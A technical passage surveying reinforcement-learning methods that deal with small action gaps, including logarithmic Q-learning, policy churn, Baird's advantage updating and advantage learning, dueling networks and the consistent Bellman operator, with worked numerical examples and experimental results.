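Van Seijen and colleagues found that neither multiplying all rewards by 100 nor raising all values by 100 made much difference. They therefore rejected the absolute size of the action gaps as the cause of the problem, since the first change should then have helped. They also rejected the gaps' size relative to the values, since the second change should then have made things worse.

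The first result follows from how the critic learns. If its weights start at zero, multiplying the rewards by 100 multiplies every estimate and every error by 100 throughout training, so the greedy policy after each sweep is the same as it would be without the scaling. Raising all values by 100 mainly adds an error that both actions share, which cancels when the agent compares them. Neither test changed the ratio of the action gaps to the errors that affect the choice. Action-gap collapse depends on this ratio, so the experiments are not evidence against it.

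Van Seijen and colleagues propose that the real problem is a large difference in gap size between states. They measure this difference by taking the base-10 logarithm of each non-zero gap and computing the standard deviation across states. In a simplified chain with no random moves and a single reward of 1 at the left end, the gap in the i-th state from the reward is γ^(i−1)(1 − γ²), except in the last state. The gap in the first state is 1.6 times the gap in the 49th at γ = 0.99, and about 280 trillion times at γ = 0.5.

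They suggest that training on squared error may produce errors of similar size in all states, whereas choosing correctly in this chain requires far smaller errors in some states than in others. They say this explanation needs further experiments. It is compatible with the 2ε argument, since an error that is harmless near the reward can be far larger than the action gaps farther from it.

Their scoring also explains why these mistakes look serious. At γ = 0.5, the agent can expect at most 0.5⁴⁸ from the 49th state, so a policy that never reaches the reward from there loses almost no discounted return. The loss in Farahmand's theorem is this discounted loss. A designer who wants the agent to collect the reward, and uses discounting only to make learning easier, would consider the same policy a complete failure.

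### Logarithmic Q-learning

To make the gaps more equal without changing the optimal policy, van Seijen and colleagues train the critic on the logarithm of the value. An ordinary value x becomes

f(x) = c ln(x + γᵏ) + d

The constants c and d, which are unrelated to the earlier ones, only scale and shift the result. The logarithm turns equal ratios into equal differences. In the simplified chain, moving right instead of left delays the reward by two steps, which multiplies the value by γ². The gap between the logarithms is therefore about 2 ln(1/γ) in every state, or 1.39 at γ = 0.5. The term γᵏ keeps the logarithm finite when x is zero, but it also prevents the method from distinguishing values much smaller than γᵏ, the value of a reward of 1 received k steps away.

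The method needs two additions to handle random outcomes and negative rewards. When outcomes are random, the average of the logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average, so a critic that averages logarithms underestimates the value. The agent therefore moves its ordinary estimate part of the way towards the new sample first, then takes the logarithm and updates the critic. Logarithms of negative numbers are undefined, so one critic learns from the positive rewards and another from the sizes of the negative ones. The agent converts both back to ordinary values and subtracts the second from the first before it chooses an action. Van Seijen and colleagues prove that, when the values are stored in a table and the step sizes decrease suitably, the result converges to the same values as ordinary Q-learning.

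On the original chain, the new method performed well at all discount factors and block widths, but the critic for negative rewards still had very unequal gaps at low discount factors. The researchers suggest that this matters less because avoiding a penalty usually requires looking only a few steps ahead.

They also added the mapping to DQN, a standard version of Q-learning with a neural network, and compared the resulting agent, LogDQN, with DQN on 55 Atari games. In a quarter of the steps, the game repeated the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. They selected the settings on six of the games, where the best discount factor was 0.99 for DQN and 0.96 for LogDQN. They report strong results for LogDQN at 0.96, which corresponds to looking about 25 steps ahead, compared with 100 at 0.99.

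The Atari results are weaker evidence about gaps than the chain results. Performance fell at much lower discount factors, which the mapping was supposed to make usable, and the researchers suspect that other settings inherited from DQN were unsuitable for those values. They also suspect that something besides the lower discount factor contributed to the good results at 0.96. They lacked time, so they took most of the settings from an earlier version of LogDQN that had no correction for random outcomes. LogDQN differs from DQN in several ways, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of more equal gaps.

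### Policy churn

So far the critic has been fully trained, with fixed errors. During training, its errors change with every update, and the greedy policy can change with them. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often this happens. They trained DoubleDQN, a variant of DQN, and R2D2, a larger agent with a memory, on 15 Atari games. They compared each agent's greedy actions before and after single updates, in states drawn from its stored experience.

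One update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2, even though a DoubleDQN update uses only 32 recorded steps. Over the ten million updates of a full run, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times. More than 50 practitioners, including three of the inventors of DQN, estimated how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states. Their median answer was 1,000, while the measured figure was about one.

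Churn can occur without noise or shared parameters if the gap is small compared with the size of an update. Schaul and colleagues describe an agent that alternates between updating its value estimates for two nearly equal actions. Suppose the true values are 100 and 99.9, the estimates start at 0 and 5, and each update moves one estimate a tenth of the way to its true value. The first estimate rises to 10, the second to 14.49, the first to 19 and the second to 23.03. Each of these updates makes the estimate it changes the higher of the two, and the greedy action switches 75 times before it settles on the better one.

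Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give an approximate formula for how far an update for one state moves a neural network's estimates for others. If the update has step size η and corrects a prediction error e, the estimate for action b in another state changes by about

η e k(b)

where k(b) measures how far the two estimates depend on the same parameters in the same way. (It is the dot product of their gradients.) If k is the same for all actions in that state, they all move together and their order stays the same. The second-best action overtakes the best one only when the difference between their changes exceeds the gap in the critic's estimates.

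Experiments by Schaul and colleagues suggest that small action gaps contribute to churn. Churn fell substantially when they used advantage learning, an update that widens the gaps by lowering the values of suboptimal actions. But the type of critic mattered more than anything else they varied in DoubleDQN's training. Churn dropped sharply when they froze enough of the network to leave a linear critic, whereas fixing the data or the learning targets had little effect. They conclude that the most likely cause of churn is noisy updates combined with a deep network in which each update can affect every state.

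Much of this churn may be harmless. Late in training, when the agents' scores had stopped improving, an update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states. The true gaps in Atari games are unknown, so the researchers also studied Catch, a small game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball and the exact values can be computed. Long after the agent had learned to play perfectly, most of the changes occurred in states where the true gap was zero. Changes became steadily rarer in states where the action mattered, as the 2ε argument predicts for a critic whose errors are shrinking.

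Churn can even help an agent that is still learning, because a changing greedy policy tries different actions. DoubleDQN normally takes a random action 1% of the time, but it did well in many games without them. When the agent also acted on an older copy of the critic, replaced only every 7,500 updates, performance collapsed in most games.

Tang and Berseth emphasise the harm from changes in the greedy action. These alter the targets for later updates, which can cause further unintended changes, and the effects accumulate. Their remedy, CHAIN, penalises changes to the critic's estimates on a separate batch of states. In tests with DoubleDQN on simplified Atari games, using six random seeds, it reduced churn and raised scores, most clearly in Asterix and Seaquest. In two agents that train a separate policy alongside the critic, stabilising the critic's estimates helped only slightly, and stabilising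 the policy often helped more.

Another experiment by Schaul and colleagues helps reconcile the two sets of results. They let DoubleDQN act on a copy of its critic and varied how often they refreshed the copy. Refreshing it about every 1,000 updates gave most of the exploration benefit, although some games gained from more frequent refreshes. An agent therefore needs far less churn than ordinary training produces, so a method such as CHAIN can remove much of the churn and still leave enough for exploration.

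## Advantage updating and advantage learning

Reducing churn steadies a critic, but the critic must still store a large value and a small difference in the same function. Leemon Baird, a researcher at a US Air Force laboratory, proposed representing the differences between actions on their own scale, so that the critic no longer needs an accuracy of one part in thousands to rank them.

### Advantage updating

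Baird (1993), in *Advantage Updating*, splits the critic into two functions. One estimates the state value V(s), and the other estimates the advantage of each action divided by the length of the time step h:

A(s, a) = [ Q(s, a) − V(s) ] / h

In the earlier example, two actions earn 1 and 0.9 per second. At sixty decisions a second, their action values are 100 and 99.9983. In Baird's representation, V is 100 and the two entries of A are 0 and −0.1, and these values stay the same however short the time step becomes.

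With γ again as the discount for a full second, the optimal V and A are the only solution to a pair of equations:

V(s) + hA(s, a) = R(s, a) + γʰ E[ V(s′) ]

max_b A(s, b) = 0

The first is the Bellman equation in new units. The second is the normalisation, which fixes the best action's advantage at zero.

A more obvious way to split the critic is to store V and, for each action, the change in value R + γʰV(s′) − V(s), and to update V only after the agent takes the action with the largest change. This method fails in an environment that Baird gives, which has eight states and two actions, one earning 2 and the other 1. A sequence of 28 updates returns every stored number to its starting value, so the critic again ranks the worst policy as the best, and the cycle can repeat forever.

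Advantage updating uses three updates instead. Let V̂ and Â be the learned estimates and m(s) the largest Â in state s.

- After the agent takes action a in state s, Â(s, a) moves a fraction η of the way towards m(s) + [R + γʰV̂(s′) − V̂(s)]/h.
- If this changes m(s), V̂(s) changes by κ/η times as much, where κ is a second learning rate.
- Between these steps, the agent picks a state and an action at random and lowers Â(s, a) by a fraction ω of m(s).

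The last update, which normalises the advantages, is needed for function approximation. Without it, the advantages could be 500 and 499.9 in one state and −300 and −300.1 in another. These values still rank the actions correctly, but a function that varies by 800 between states and by 0.1 between actions is as hard to fit as Q was. Normalising brings the best advantage in both states back towards zero.

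Baird proves that the first two updates lead to an optimal policy when the values are stored in a table, the learning rates decrease suitably and κ eventually equals ηh. A separate proof shows that normalising alone brings the best advantage to zero. Baird expected a proof for all three updates together but did not have one.

The first proof shows that, when κ = ηh, V̂ + h(Â − m) changes exactly as Q-learning would change its estimate of Q. For a tabular critic with κ = ηh, the learning updates are therefore Q-learning in different units. Any gain in speed must come from choosing the learning rates separately, from normalising, or from how an approximate critic fits the rescaled function.

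### Speed compared with Q-learning

Baird compared the two methods on a small control problem. The state x is a position on a line, the action u is a velocity, and reward accumulates at a rate of −(x² + u²), so the agent should approach zero without moving too fast. The best velocity is a constant times the position. Both critics used quadratic functions that could represent the optimal values exactly.

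For each method, 100 learners started from different random weights. Baird counted the time steps until their average error in the policy constant fell below 0.001.

| Step length | Q-learning | Advantage updating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382 | 196 |
| 0.1 | 239 | 214 |
| 0.01 | 1,003 | 216 |
| 0.001 | 9,032 | 216 |
| 0.0001 | 96,764 | 216 |
| 0.000001 | 10,524,463 | 216 |

Q-learning needed roughly 10/h steps once the step length h was small. At the shortest step length on which Baird ran both methods, 0.0000003, it needed 34.7 million steps, about 160,000 times as many as advantage updating. Baird averaged the two longest Q-learning runs over 10 learners instead of 100. He searched for the best learning rate for Q-learning to two significant digits at every step length, and tuned advantage updating less carefully.

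The formula for the optimal Q in this problem explains the slowdown. The weights on xu and u² are proportional to the step length h, while the weight on x² is not. The policy depends only on the ratio of the xu and u² weights. When h is one millionth, these two weights must be accurate to around a billionth for the policy to be correct to three decimal places. In A, the weights on xu and u² do not shrink with h.

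The comparison favours advantage updating in a way that would not carry over to a robot. Baird drew a new random state for every update, so 216 steps covered the whole range of positions. A real agent that took 216 steps of a millionth of a second would have barely moved and learned about only one position. Baird's learning rate for V stayed at 0.3 or above at every step length, but the convergence proof requires it to shrink with h, so the proof does not cover the runs in which the method did best.

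Baird also added random noise to the reward at a step length of 0.1. Without noise, the two methods needed 239 and 235 steps. At the highest noise level, up to 0.0016 either way, Q-learning needed 13,183 steps and advantage updating needed 1,902. Baird did not test noise at very short steps, where dividing by h magnifies it most.

### Residual-gradient training

Updating a table changes one entry at a time, but updating a critic with shared parameters can also change its learning target. Suppose one parameter w gives the first state a value of w and the second a value of 2w. The first state leads to the second, there are no rewards, and the discount is 0.9 per step, so both true values are zero. If w starts at 1, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, and the ordinary update raises w towards it. The target, 1.8w, then rises faster than the estimate, w, so training on this transition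 alone makes w grow without limit.

Residual-gradient training avoids this by adjusting the parameters to reduce the squared error in the Bellman equation, accounting for their effect on both sides. Here the error is 1.8w − w = 0.8w, so reducing its square moves w toward zero, the correct answer.

For advantage updating, Baird applied the method to the sum of two squared errors:

( [R + γʰV̂(s′) − V̂(s)]/h − Â(s, a) + m(s) )² + m(s)²

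The second term makes the separate normalising update unnecessary, so a single rule with one learning rate replaces three rules with three rates. The pairing with residual gradients was mainly for stability. In the missile game, Harmon and colleagues got usable results from advantage updating only in its residual-gradient form.

If the next state is random, the method distorts the values when it reduces the squared error from one sample, because that error includes chance variation as well as the critic's mistake. Baird's solution needs two independent next states for the same state and action, one to measure the error and the other to calculate how the error changes with the parameters. A simulator can supply both, but an agent in the real world can rarely return to the same state to sample another.

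*Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) acknowledges that residual-gradient training can also be very slow. For a state that always leads back to itself with reward r and a discount of 0.99 per step, the error is r − 0.01V̂. Raising V̂ by 1 therefore reduces the error by only 0.01, and the residual-gradient step is a hundredth of the ordinary one. Shorter time steps make this worse because the discount per step gets closer to 1. Advantage updating cancels this effect by dividing by the time step h, since (1 − γʰ)/h stays nearly constant as h shrinks. This may partly explain why residual-gradient training worked with advantage updating in the missile game but failed with Q-learning.

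Baird's 1995 paper proposes a wider class of residual algorithms, which includes the ordinary and residual-gradient updates as special cases and aims to combine the speed of the ordinary update with the guaranteed convergence of the residual-gradient update. Most later deep reinforcement learning kept the ordinary update. *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that DQN and similar methods have been very successful with this update, even though it can diverge. It also notes that residual-gradient methods are guaranteed to reach a local minimum under mild conditions.

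### Advantage learning

Advantage updating needs two functions and a procedure to keep one of them normalised. Its successor, advantage learning, needs only one function and no normalisation. Baird included it in the 1995 paper and developed it further in a 1999 doctoral thesis.

Despite the name, the stored function is not the advantage but a stretched version of the action value, written here as Q_K. Let M(s) be the largest Q_K in state s. The operator replaces each entry by

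M(s) + ( R(s, a) + γʰ E[ M(s′) ] − M(s) ) / K

where K = Ch and C is a positive constant that the designer chooses. If K is 1, the two M(s) terms cancel and leave the ordinary Bellman operator.

The values at which this operator stops changing anything follow in three steps:

1. At a fixed point, Q_K(s, a) equals the expression above for every state and action.
2. Take the largest value over the actions on both sides. The left side becomes M(s). The right side becomes M(s) plus 1/K times the largest value of R(s, a) + γʰE[M(s′)] − M(s), so that largest value must be zero. Hence M(s) = max_a ( R(s, a) + γʰE[M(s′)] ). This is the Bellman equation for state values, and V is its only solution, so M = V.
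3. With M = V, the expression R(s, a) + γʰE[M(s′)] is the true action value Q(s, a). Substituting both into the operator gives

Q_K(s, a) = V(s) − ( V(s) − Q(s, a) ) / K

The best action keeps its true value, because V − Q is zero for it. Every other action's value drops, so that its gap from the best action's value is the true gap divided by K. Since the true gaps and K both shrink in proportion to h, the stretched gaps stay the same size at every step length.

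Designers can also set K directly as 1 − α, where α is the gap weight. With α = 0.9, K is 0.1 and gaps grow tenfold, so the earlier values of 100.0 and 99.9 become 100 and 99. A critic whose errors are below 0.5 now ranks them correctly. The action's share of the fitting loss rises about a hundredfold, from 0.0025% to 0.25% in the earlier example with a gap of 1.

Enlarging the gap helps only with errors that do not grow with it. The operator also divides the noise in each sampled reward and next state by K, so with K = 0.1 both the gap and the noise are ten times as large, and an agent must average just as many samples as before to tell two actions apart.

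A small K can also make the operator unstable if each application replaces the old values completely. For example, with one state, one action, a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.5 per step, the true value is 2. With K = 0.1, the operator turns a value x into 10 − 4x. Starting from 2.1, it produces 1.6, then 3.6, then −4.4. The agent therefore has to move only part of the way to the new value each time. Moving a fraction K of the way turns x into 1 + 0.5x, and repeating this update converges to 2. In general, this partial update gives the form of advantage learning that Bellemare and colleagues later analysed.

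### Separating value and advantage in a neural network

Another line of work leaves the gaps at their true size and changes how the critic learns them. *Differential Eligibility Vectors for Advantage Updating and Gradient Methods* (Melo, 2011) shows how an update can make a critic more accurate but spoil its ranking of actions. In its example, an agent with a single state chooses equally often between two actions, which earn 5 and 1. With a discount of 0.95, their values are 62 and 58. The critic has two parameters, both starting at zero. It estimates the better action's value as their sum, and the worse action's value as twice the first parameter plus the second.

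After the agent takes the better action once and earns 5, the ordinary update with a step size of 1 sets both parameters to 5. The estimates become 10 for the better action and 15 for the worse one, which are closer to the true values than before but in the wrong order. Melo's method first subtracts the average effect of each parameter across the actions. The estimates then become −2.5 and −5, which are further from the true values but in the right order. Melo proves that the method converges for a fixed policy under a condition that a suitable setting can always meet. The method approximates the advantages without a separate value function. The paper contains no experiments.

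Dueling networks brought separate estimates into deep reinforcement learning. The design comes from Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The early layers of the network are shared, and the later layers split into two streams, one with a single output for the state value and the other with one output per action. The network combines them as

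Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (average of A(s, b) over all actions b)

Without subtracting the average A, adding 10 to V and taking 10 from every A would leave Q unchanged, so training could not determine V or A. Subtracting the largest A instead would make V the value of the best action, as in Baird's normalisation. Wang and colleagues chose the average because it made training more stable, although V is then off by a constant in each state.

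"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" first tested how well a network learned the values of a fixed policy in a set of three connected corridors. With five actions, the dueling network and a single-stream network learned at about the same speed. When extra actions that did nothing brought the total to 10 and 20, the dueling network learned faster. The paper then compared the two designs by training DoubleDQN with each on 57 Atari games, using networks of about the same size. The dueling version scored higher on 43 games, including 26 of the 30 games with 18 actions. Its median score was 152% of the human score, compared with 133% for the single-stream version.

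Wang and colleagues explain the results partly by small action gaps. After ordinary training on the game Seaquest, the average gap was about 0.04 and the average state value about 15, so a little noise could reorder the actions. They describe the dueling network as robust to this noise, but do not report how often its ranking of actions changed. In their Seaquest tests, the dueling design raised the score from 16,453 to 50,254 with standard training, but lowered it from 26,358 to 932 when the agent replayed its most surprising experiences more often.

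A dueling network trains on the ordinary error in Q, without the rescaling used in Baird's methods, so a gap accounts for the same tiny share of the loss as before. The advantage stream has some parameters of its own, which reduces the competition with details of the state, but both streams still share the early layers.

### When a separate state value helps

Daley, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values*, examine when learning two functions is better than learning one. They distinguish QV-learning, which learns Q and V and uses V in the targets for Q, from AV-learning, which learns V and the advantages and adds them to get Q. Dueling networks are a form of AV-learning.

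For a fixed policy, the average QV-learning update provably shrinks the largest error across Q and V to at most γ times its previous size, even if V has not yet converged. QV-learning was compared with Expected Sarsa, a standard method that learns only Q, on a task with four states and between 2 and 18 actions. Every action led to a random state, and only the first earned a reward. QV-learning was faster, and its lead grew with the number of actions because a single V summarises them all. Its estimates were also noisier, so with a constant step size Expected Sarsa would have become more accurate after longer training.

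The benefit disappears when the agent is trying to learn the best policy. QVMAX, the usual version of QV-learning for this, updates V with the reward from whatever action the agent took, including poor ones. Daley and colleagues prove that the optimal values are generally not a fixed point of this method. In their test with 18 actions chosen at random and γ = 0.99, solving the two updates gives the best action a value of about 53 instead of the true 100. The values of the other actions are too low by the same amount, so the agent would still choose the best action, but a compensation term computed from these values could be badly wrong.

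Moving V towards the largest Q in the state corrects the bias, and the optimal values are then provably the only fixed point. But V is now just a delayed copy of the largest Q, which the agent could read directly. In the experiments, the corrected method matched Q-learning at a step size of 1 and was slightly slower at smaller ones.

AV-learning did much better. Daley and colleagues derive the tabular form of a dueling network's update. For prediction error e, step size η and n actions, V rises by ηe, the advantage of the chosen action rises by ηe(1 − 1/n) and every other advantage falls by ηe/n. The average action value therefore changes by ηe, compared with ηe/n in Q-learning. Both methods change the difference between the chosen action's value and any other action's value by ηe. With 18 actions, a dueling update corrects the average action value 18 times as fast as Q-learning but corrects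 the gaps between actions at the same rate.

In the same four-state environment, with small changes to the rewards and the discount factor, the dueling update reduced the error in Q far faster than Q-learning did. This error is a poor measure of whether the actions are ranked correctly, because with 18 actions the best one was worth 1,000 and the rest 998. *Spectral Analysis of Dueling Q-Learning* (2026) has since proved that the dueling update with the average subtracted converges.

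With neural networks, the benefit of dueling was less clear. On MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, neither DQN nor its dueling version was better overall in 30 runs per game. Daley and colleagues then developed Regularized Dueling Q-learning, which replaces the subtraction with a penalty on the squares of V and the advantages. Like the subtraction, this penalty removes the ambiguity between V and the advantages. The new method beat both DQN and dueling DQN on all five games.

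The penalty draws the critic towards the smallest numbers that add up to the right action values, which makes V equal to the sum of the advantages. For two actions worth 100 and 99.9, V is about 66.63 and the advantages are 33.37 and 33.27. The advantages again share a common value much larger than the difference between them, which Baird's normalisation was meant to prevent. The method's success is therefore not evidence that giving the gap its own scale improves play. It fits better with the idea that the improvement comes from learning the common level quickly.

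Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, achieve much the same effect without a second stream. The network produces one number per action, and a fixed final layer adds k times their average to each. With k = 2, outputs of 3 and 1 become 7 and 5, so the layer leaves the difference between them unchanged. Because the actions share this average, correcting an error in one action's value adjusts all of them. With k equal to the number of actions, the paper's usual setting, the values 100 and 99.9 again correspond to outputs of 33.37 and 33.27. A larger k would reduce the common level in the outputs further, but would make the learning problem numerically unstable.

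Adding the layer to DQN and to a distributional method improved their overall results on 57 Atari games. With DQN, it also produced larger action gaps and much less overestimation. This is more direct evidence about gaps than the earlier dueling experiments. However, the true gaps in these games are unknown, so a larger learned gap may be more accurate or exaggerated.

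## The consistent Bellman operator

Advantage learning widens every gap by the same factor, which the designer must choose. Bellemare and colleagues derived a separate factor for each state and action. They started from a mismatch between what an action value measures and how a greedy agent behaves.

The optimal value of a suboptimal action is the reward an agent can expect if it takes that action once and acts perfectly from then on. If the action leads back to the same state, this value includes the reward from choosing correctly the second time. But a greedy agent with a fixed critic makes the same choice whenever it returns to a state, so if the critic ranks the wrong action first, the agent will keep taking that action. The action gap is the expected reward lost by making the mistake once, which can be much less than the reward lost by repeating it.

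### The cake example

Bellemare and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Eating earns a reward of 1, but half the time it moves the agent permanently to a bad state. Abstaining earns nothing and leaves the agent where it is. The bad state is worth −2(1 + ε)/γ whatever the agent does there, where ε is now a small positive number, not the critic's error.

Let V be the value of the first state under whatever policy the agent follows later. The two actions are then worth

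Q(eat) = 1 + γ[ ½V − ½ · 2(1 + ε)/γ ] = ½γV − ε

Q(abstain) = γV

The best policy is to abstain forever, which makes V zero. Abstaining is then worth 0 and eating is worth −ε, so the action gap is ε. However, −ε is the value of eating once and abstaining ever after. If the agent eats at every opportunity, V must satisfy

V = ½γV − ε, so V = −ε / (1 − γ/2)

The difference in value between abstaining and repeatedly eating is therefore ε/(1 − γ/2). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this difference is 0.18, while the ordinary gap is 0.1. A critic that overrates eating by slightly more than 0.1 makes the agent lose 0.18.

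The two figures are close here because eating quickly leads to the bad state. They are much further apart in the earlier example with sixty decisions a second, where the gap was 0.0017 but taking the worse action at every step lowered the return by 10.

### Repeating the action after a return

One solution would be to value each action in a state as if the agent would take it on every future visit to that state and act optimally everywhere else. Bellemare and colleagues considered this definition but saw no way to turn it into a practical update, because each action in each state would need its own policy.

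Their consistent Bellman operator applies the idea only when the agent returns to the same state on the very next step. It replaces each stored value Q̂(s, a) by

R(s, a) + γ E[ F ]

where F depends on the next state s′:

- If s′ is a different state, F is the largest Q̂ in s′, as in the ordinary Bellman operator.
- If s′ is s again, F is Q̂(s, a), the value of taking the same action again.

Suppose the current estimates are 0 for eating and 1 for abstaining. The agent eats, earns 1 and stays in the first state. With γ = 0.9, the ordinary target for eating is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, because it assumes that the agent will abstain next. The consistent target is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.

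Gluzman (2019), in seminar slides that use the same estimates, describes another way to widen the action gap. The designer adds a copy of the state for each action that can lead back to it, and the agent has to repeat that action in the copy. The ordinary Bellman operator then gives the same gap as the consistent operator, but the problem has more states.

Neither version covers longer loops. If a bad action takes the agent to a second state and then back to the first, the operator still assumes that the agent will choose correctly when it returns, so the gap doesn't change.

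### How much each gap grows

The two operators differ only when the agent returns to s, which happens with probability P(s | s, a). The ordinary operator then uses V̂(s), the largest Q̂ in s, and the consistent operator uses Q̂(s, a). The consistent update is therefore

(ordinary Bellman update) − γP(s | s, a) [ V̂(s) − Q̂(s, a) ]

This is advantage learning with γP(s | s, a) in place of the constant gap weight α.

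Repeated updates converge to a single table of values. If two tables differ by at most d in any entry, each of the two possible values of F also differs by at most d between them, so after one update the tables differ by at most γd. Kadurha, Moutouo and Gaba (2025), in *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms*, prove this formally but do not establish how the resulting values compare with the ordinary ones. Lu, Squillante and Wu (2018), in *A Family of Robust Stochastic Operators for Reinforcement Learning*, wrongly state that the operator has no fixed point.

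The comparison takes only a few lines. Let V and Q be the true optimal values, and suppose for now that the largest Q̂ in each state is V(s). The ordinary update then gives Q(s, a), so at the fixed point

Q̂ = Q − γP [ V − Q̂ ]

Subtracting both sides from V gives

V − Q̂ = (V − Q) + γP [ V − Q̂ ]

and collecting the terms in V − Q̂ gives

V − Q̂ = (V − Q) / (1 − γP)

The right-hand side is zero for the best action and positive for every worse one, so the largest Q̂ in each state is V(s), as assumed. The operator has only one fixed point, so Q̂ must be it. The best action keeps its true value, and the operator divides every other action's shortfall by 1 − γP(s | s, a). In the cake example P is ½, which again gives ε/(1 − γ/2).

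With γ = 0.99, the factor ranges from 1 to 100:

| Probability of returning to the same state | Factor by which the shortfall grows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.99 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 |

Because the factor depends on the action, the operator can change the order of the suboptimal actions. Suppose three actions are worth 100, 99 and 98, and the second returns to the same state 90% of the time while the third never does. The second action's value drops to 90.8 and the third's stays at 98. The third action is now second best, so the action gap grows only from 1 to 2.

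As with advantage learning, wider gaps help only with errors that do not grow with the gaps. If an agent estimates rewards and transition probabilities from limited data, stores its values in a table and runs either operator to convergence, it finds the best policy for the estimated model. It therefore chooses the same actions and makes the same mistakes with both operators. Bellemare and colleagues leave open whether the consistent operator is ever less efficient than the ordinary operator at identifying the best action from samples.

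### Grouping states into cells

In most control problems, an agent almost never stays in exactly the same state from one step to the next. A moving robot's position changes at every step, so P(s | s, a) is zero and the consistent operator is identical to the ordinary Bellman operator.

Bellemare and colleagues solve this by grouping states, in the simplest case into cells that each store one value per action. To update a cell's value for an action, the operator takes a state from the cell, applies the action and finds the cell that contains the next state. If this is the same cell, the operator computes the update as if the agent will repeat the action. P is now the probability of staying in the cell.

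This probability rises as the time step gets shorter, which is when the ordinary gaps shrink. Suppose that an agent takes τ seconds to cross a cell whichever action it chooses, and that its starting position in the cell is random. In a step of h seconds, it leaves the cell with probability h/τ. If the two actions differ by g per second, the ordinary gap is gh. With β again as the discount rate per second, the divisor is

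1 − γʰ(1 − h/τ) ≈ h(β + 1/τ)

The step length cancels, and the gap is about g/(β + 1/τ). With the earlier values of 0.1 for g and 0.01 for β, and a cell-crossing time τ of 2 seconds, the gap is about 0.2 at both one and sixty decisions a second. The ordinary gaps at those rates are 0.1 and 0.0017. The operator in effect values a mistaken action as if the agent repeated it until it left the cell.

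Baird also made the action gap independent of the step length h, by dividing it by a constant times h. With the consistent Bellman operator, the size of the cells sets the scale of the gap. Larger cells give wider gaps, but they also make the critic treat more states as identical, so the values it converges to may be less accurate.

### Interpolating between grid points

Values that jump at the edge of each cell are a crude approximation. A smoother critic stores values at the points of a grid and estimates the value anywhere else as a weighted average of the values at the surrounding points. In two dimensions, a state that lies a fraction u of the way across a grid square and v of the way up gives weights of (1 − u)(1 − v), u(1 − v), (1 − u)v and uv to the lower-left, lower-right, upper-left and upper-right corners. With six features, the average is taken over 64 corners.

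The weight on the starting point replaces the probability of return. If an action moves the agent a short distance from grid point z, most of the weight stays on z, so the operator treats the move largely as a return to z, even though the motion may be completely predictable.

An agent without a model of its environment has to interpolate each action's value separately and then pick the action with the highest result. Let w be the weight of z at the next state s′. The natural consistent version replaces the contribution of z with the value of repeating action a there:

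R(z, a) + γ E[ max_b { Q̂(s′, b) − w [ Q̂(z, b) − Q̂(z, a) ] } ]

However, this version can raise a value when it should only lower it. Suppose action a is worth 10 at z and 0 at the neighbouring point, while action b is worth 0 at z and 10 at the neighbour. If the next state lies halfway between the two points, both actions have an interpolated value of 5. For action b, the replacement changes the value used at z from 0 to 10, so the average rises to 10. Bellemare and colleagues note that this version does not preserve optimality, so they compute both the ordinary and the consistent target and use the smaller one. The resulting operator preserves optimality and never narrows a gap, by their general theorem.

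### The bicycle experiment

Bellemare and colleagues tested the interpolated operator on a simulated bicycle, which the agent had to balance and ride to a goal 1 km to the north. Each step lasted a hundredth of a second, and a successful ride usually took at least 50,000 steps (more than eight minutes), so a single action had very little effect on the outcome.

The critic used six features: two angles, their rates of change, the goal's direction relative to the bicycle, and its distance. With 10 grid points per feature, it stored values at a million points. Each grid interval in the direction feature covered 36 degrees, while a single step usually changed the direction by less than 0.18 degrees, so the agent spent nearly all its time between grid points. If only the direction had changed, a step from a grid point would have left at least 99.5% of the weight on that point. With a discount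 factor of 0.99, the gap formula then gives a factor of about 67 or more, though changes in the other features would have reduced it.

A discount factor of 0.99 also means that the agent looked only about one second ahead, so at the start of a ride the reward of 1 for reaching the goal was negligible. The supplement by Bellemare and colleagues gives the reward for all other steps, apart from a penalty for falling, as

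0.001 × (π²/4 − ψ² − 1)

where ψ is the angle between the bicycle's heading and the goal. Riding straight at the goal earned about 0.0015 per step, and circling it at a right angle lost 0.001.

To compare the operators without the effects of exploration, the researchers used value iteration, which updates every grid point and action in each round. They sampled one next state for each update and moved the stored value a tenth of the way to the target.

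Policies from the consistent operator learned to balance after fewer iterations than those from the ordinary operator, and they reached the goal sooner. The researchers plotted sample rides after every 100 iterations, up to 1,000. Early policies from the ordinary operator circled the goal forever, while the consistent operator quickly produced successful rides. The difference was larger on a coarser grid with 8 points per feature. In the supplement, which covers both grids, the researchers report that the ordinary operator failed to find a solution and the consistent one succeeded.

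Philip Thomas, who co-wrote the paper, published a reimplementation, *Consistent Bellman Operator*, that gave similar results on the bicycle task, but he notes that his plot and the original each used only one trial. He could not get the ordinary operator to work on the bicycle, although both operators gave decent results on five simpler control tasks.

### Why the policies differed between grid points

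According to Bellemare and colleagues, the limiting state values under the two operators agree at the grid points but can differ considerably between those points. They attribute the better riding to the lower values of suboptimal actions at the grid points, which improve the policy inside the grid cells.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose action a is better by g₁ at one grid point and action b is better by g₂ at the next. At a fraction u of the way from the first point to the second, the agent chooses a if

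(1 − u)g₁ > ug₂, which means u < g₁/(g₁ + g₂)

If the gaps are equal, the agent switches from a to b at the midpoint. If the consistent operator multiplies the first gap by 9 and the second by 3, the agent switches three quarters of the way across. The agent still chooses the same action at each grid point under both operators, but the consistent operator gives more weight to the point where a mistake would last longer.

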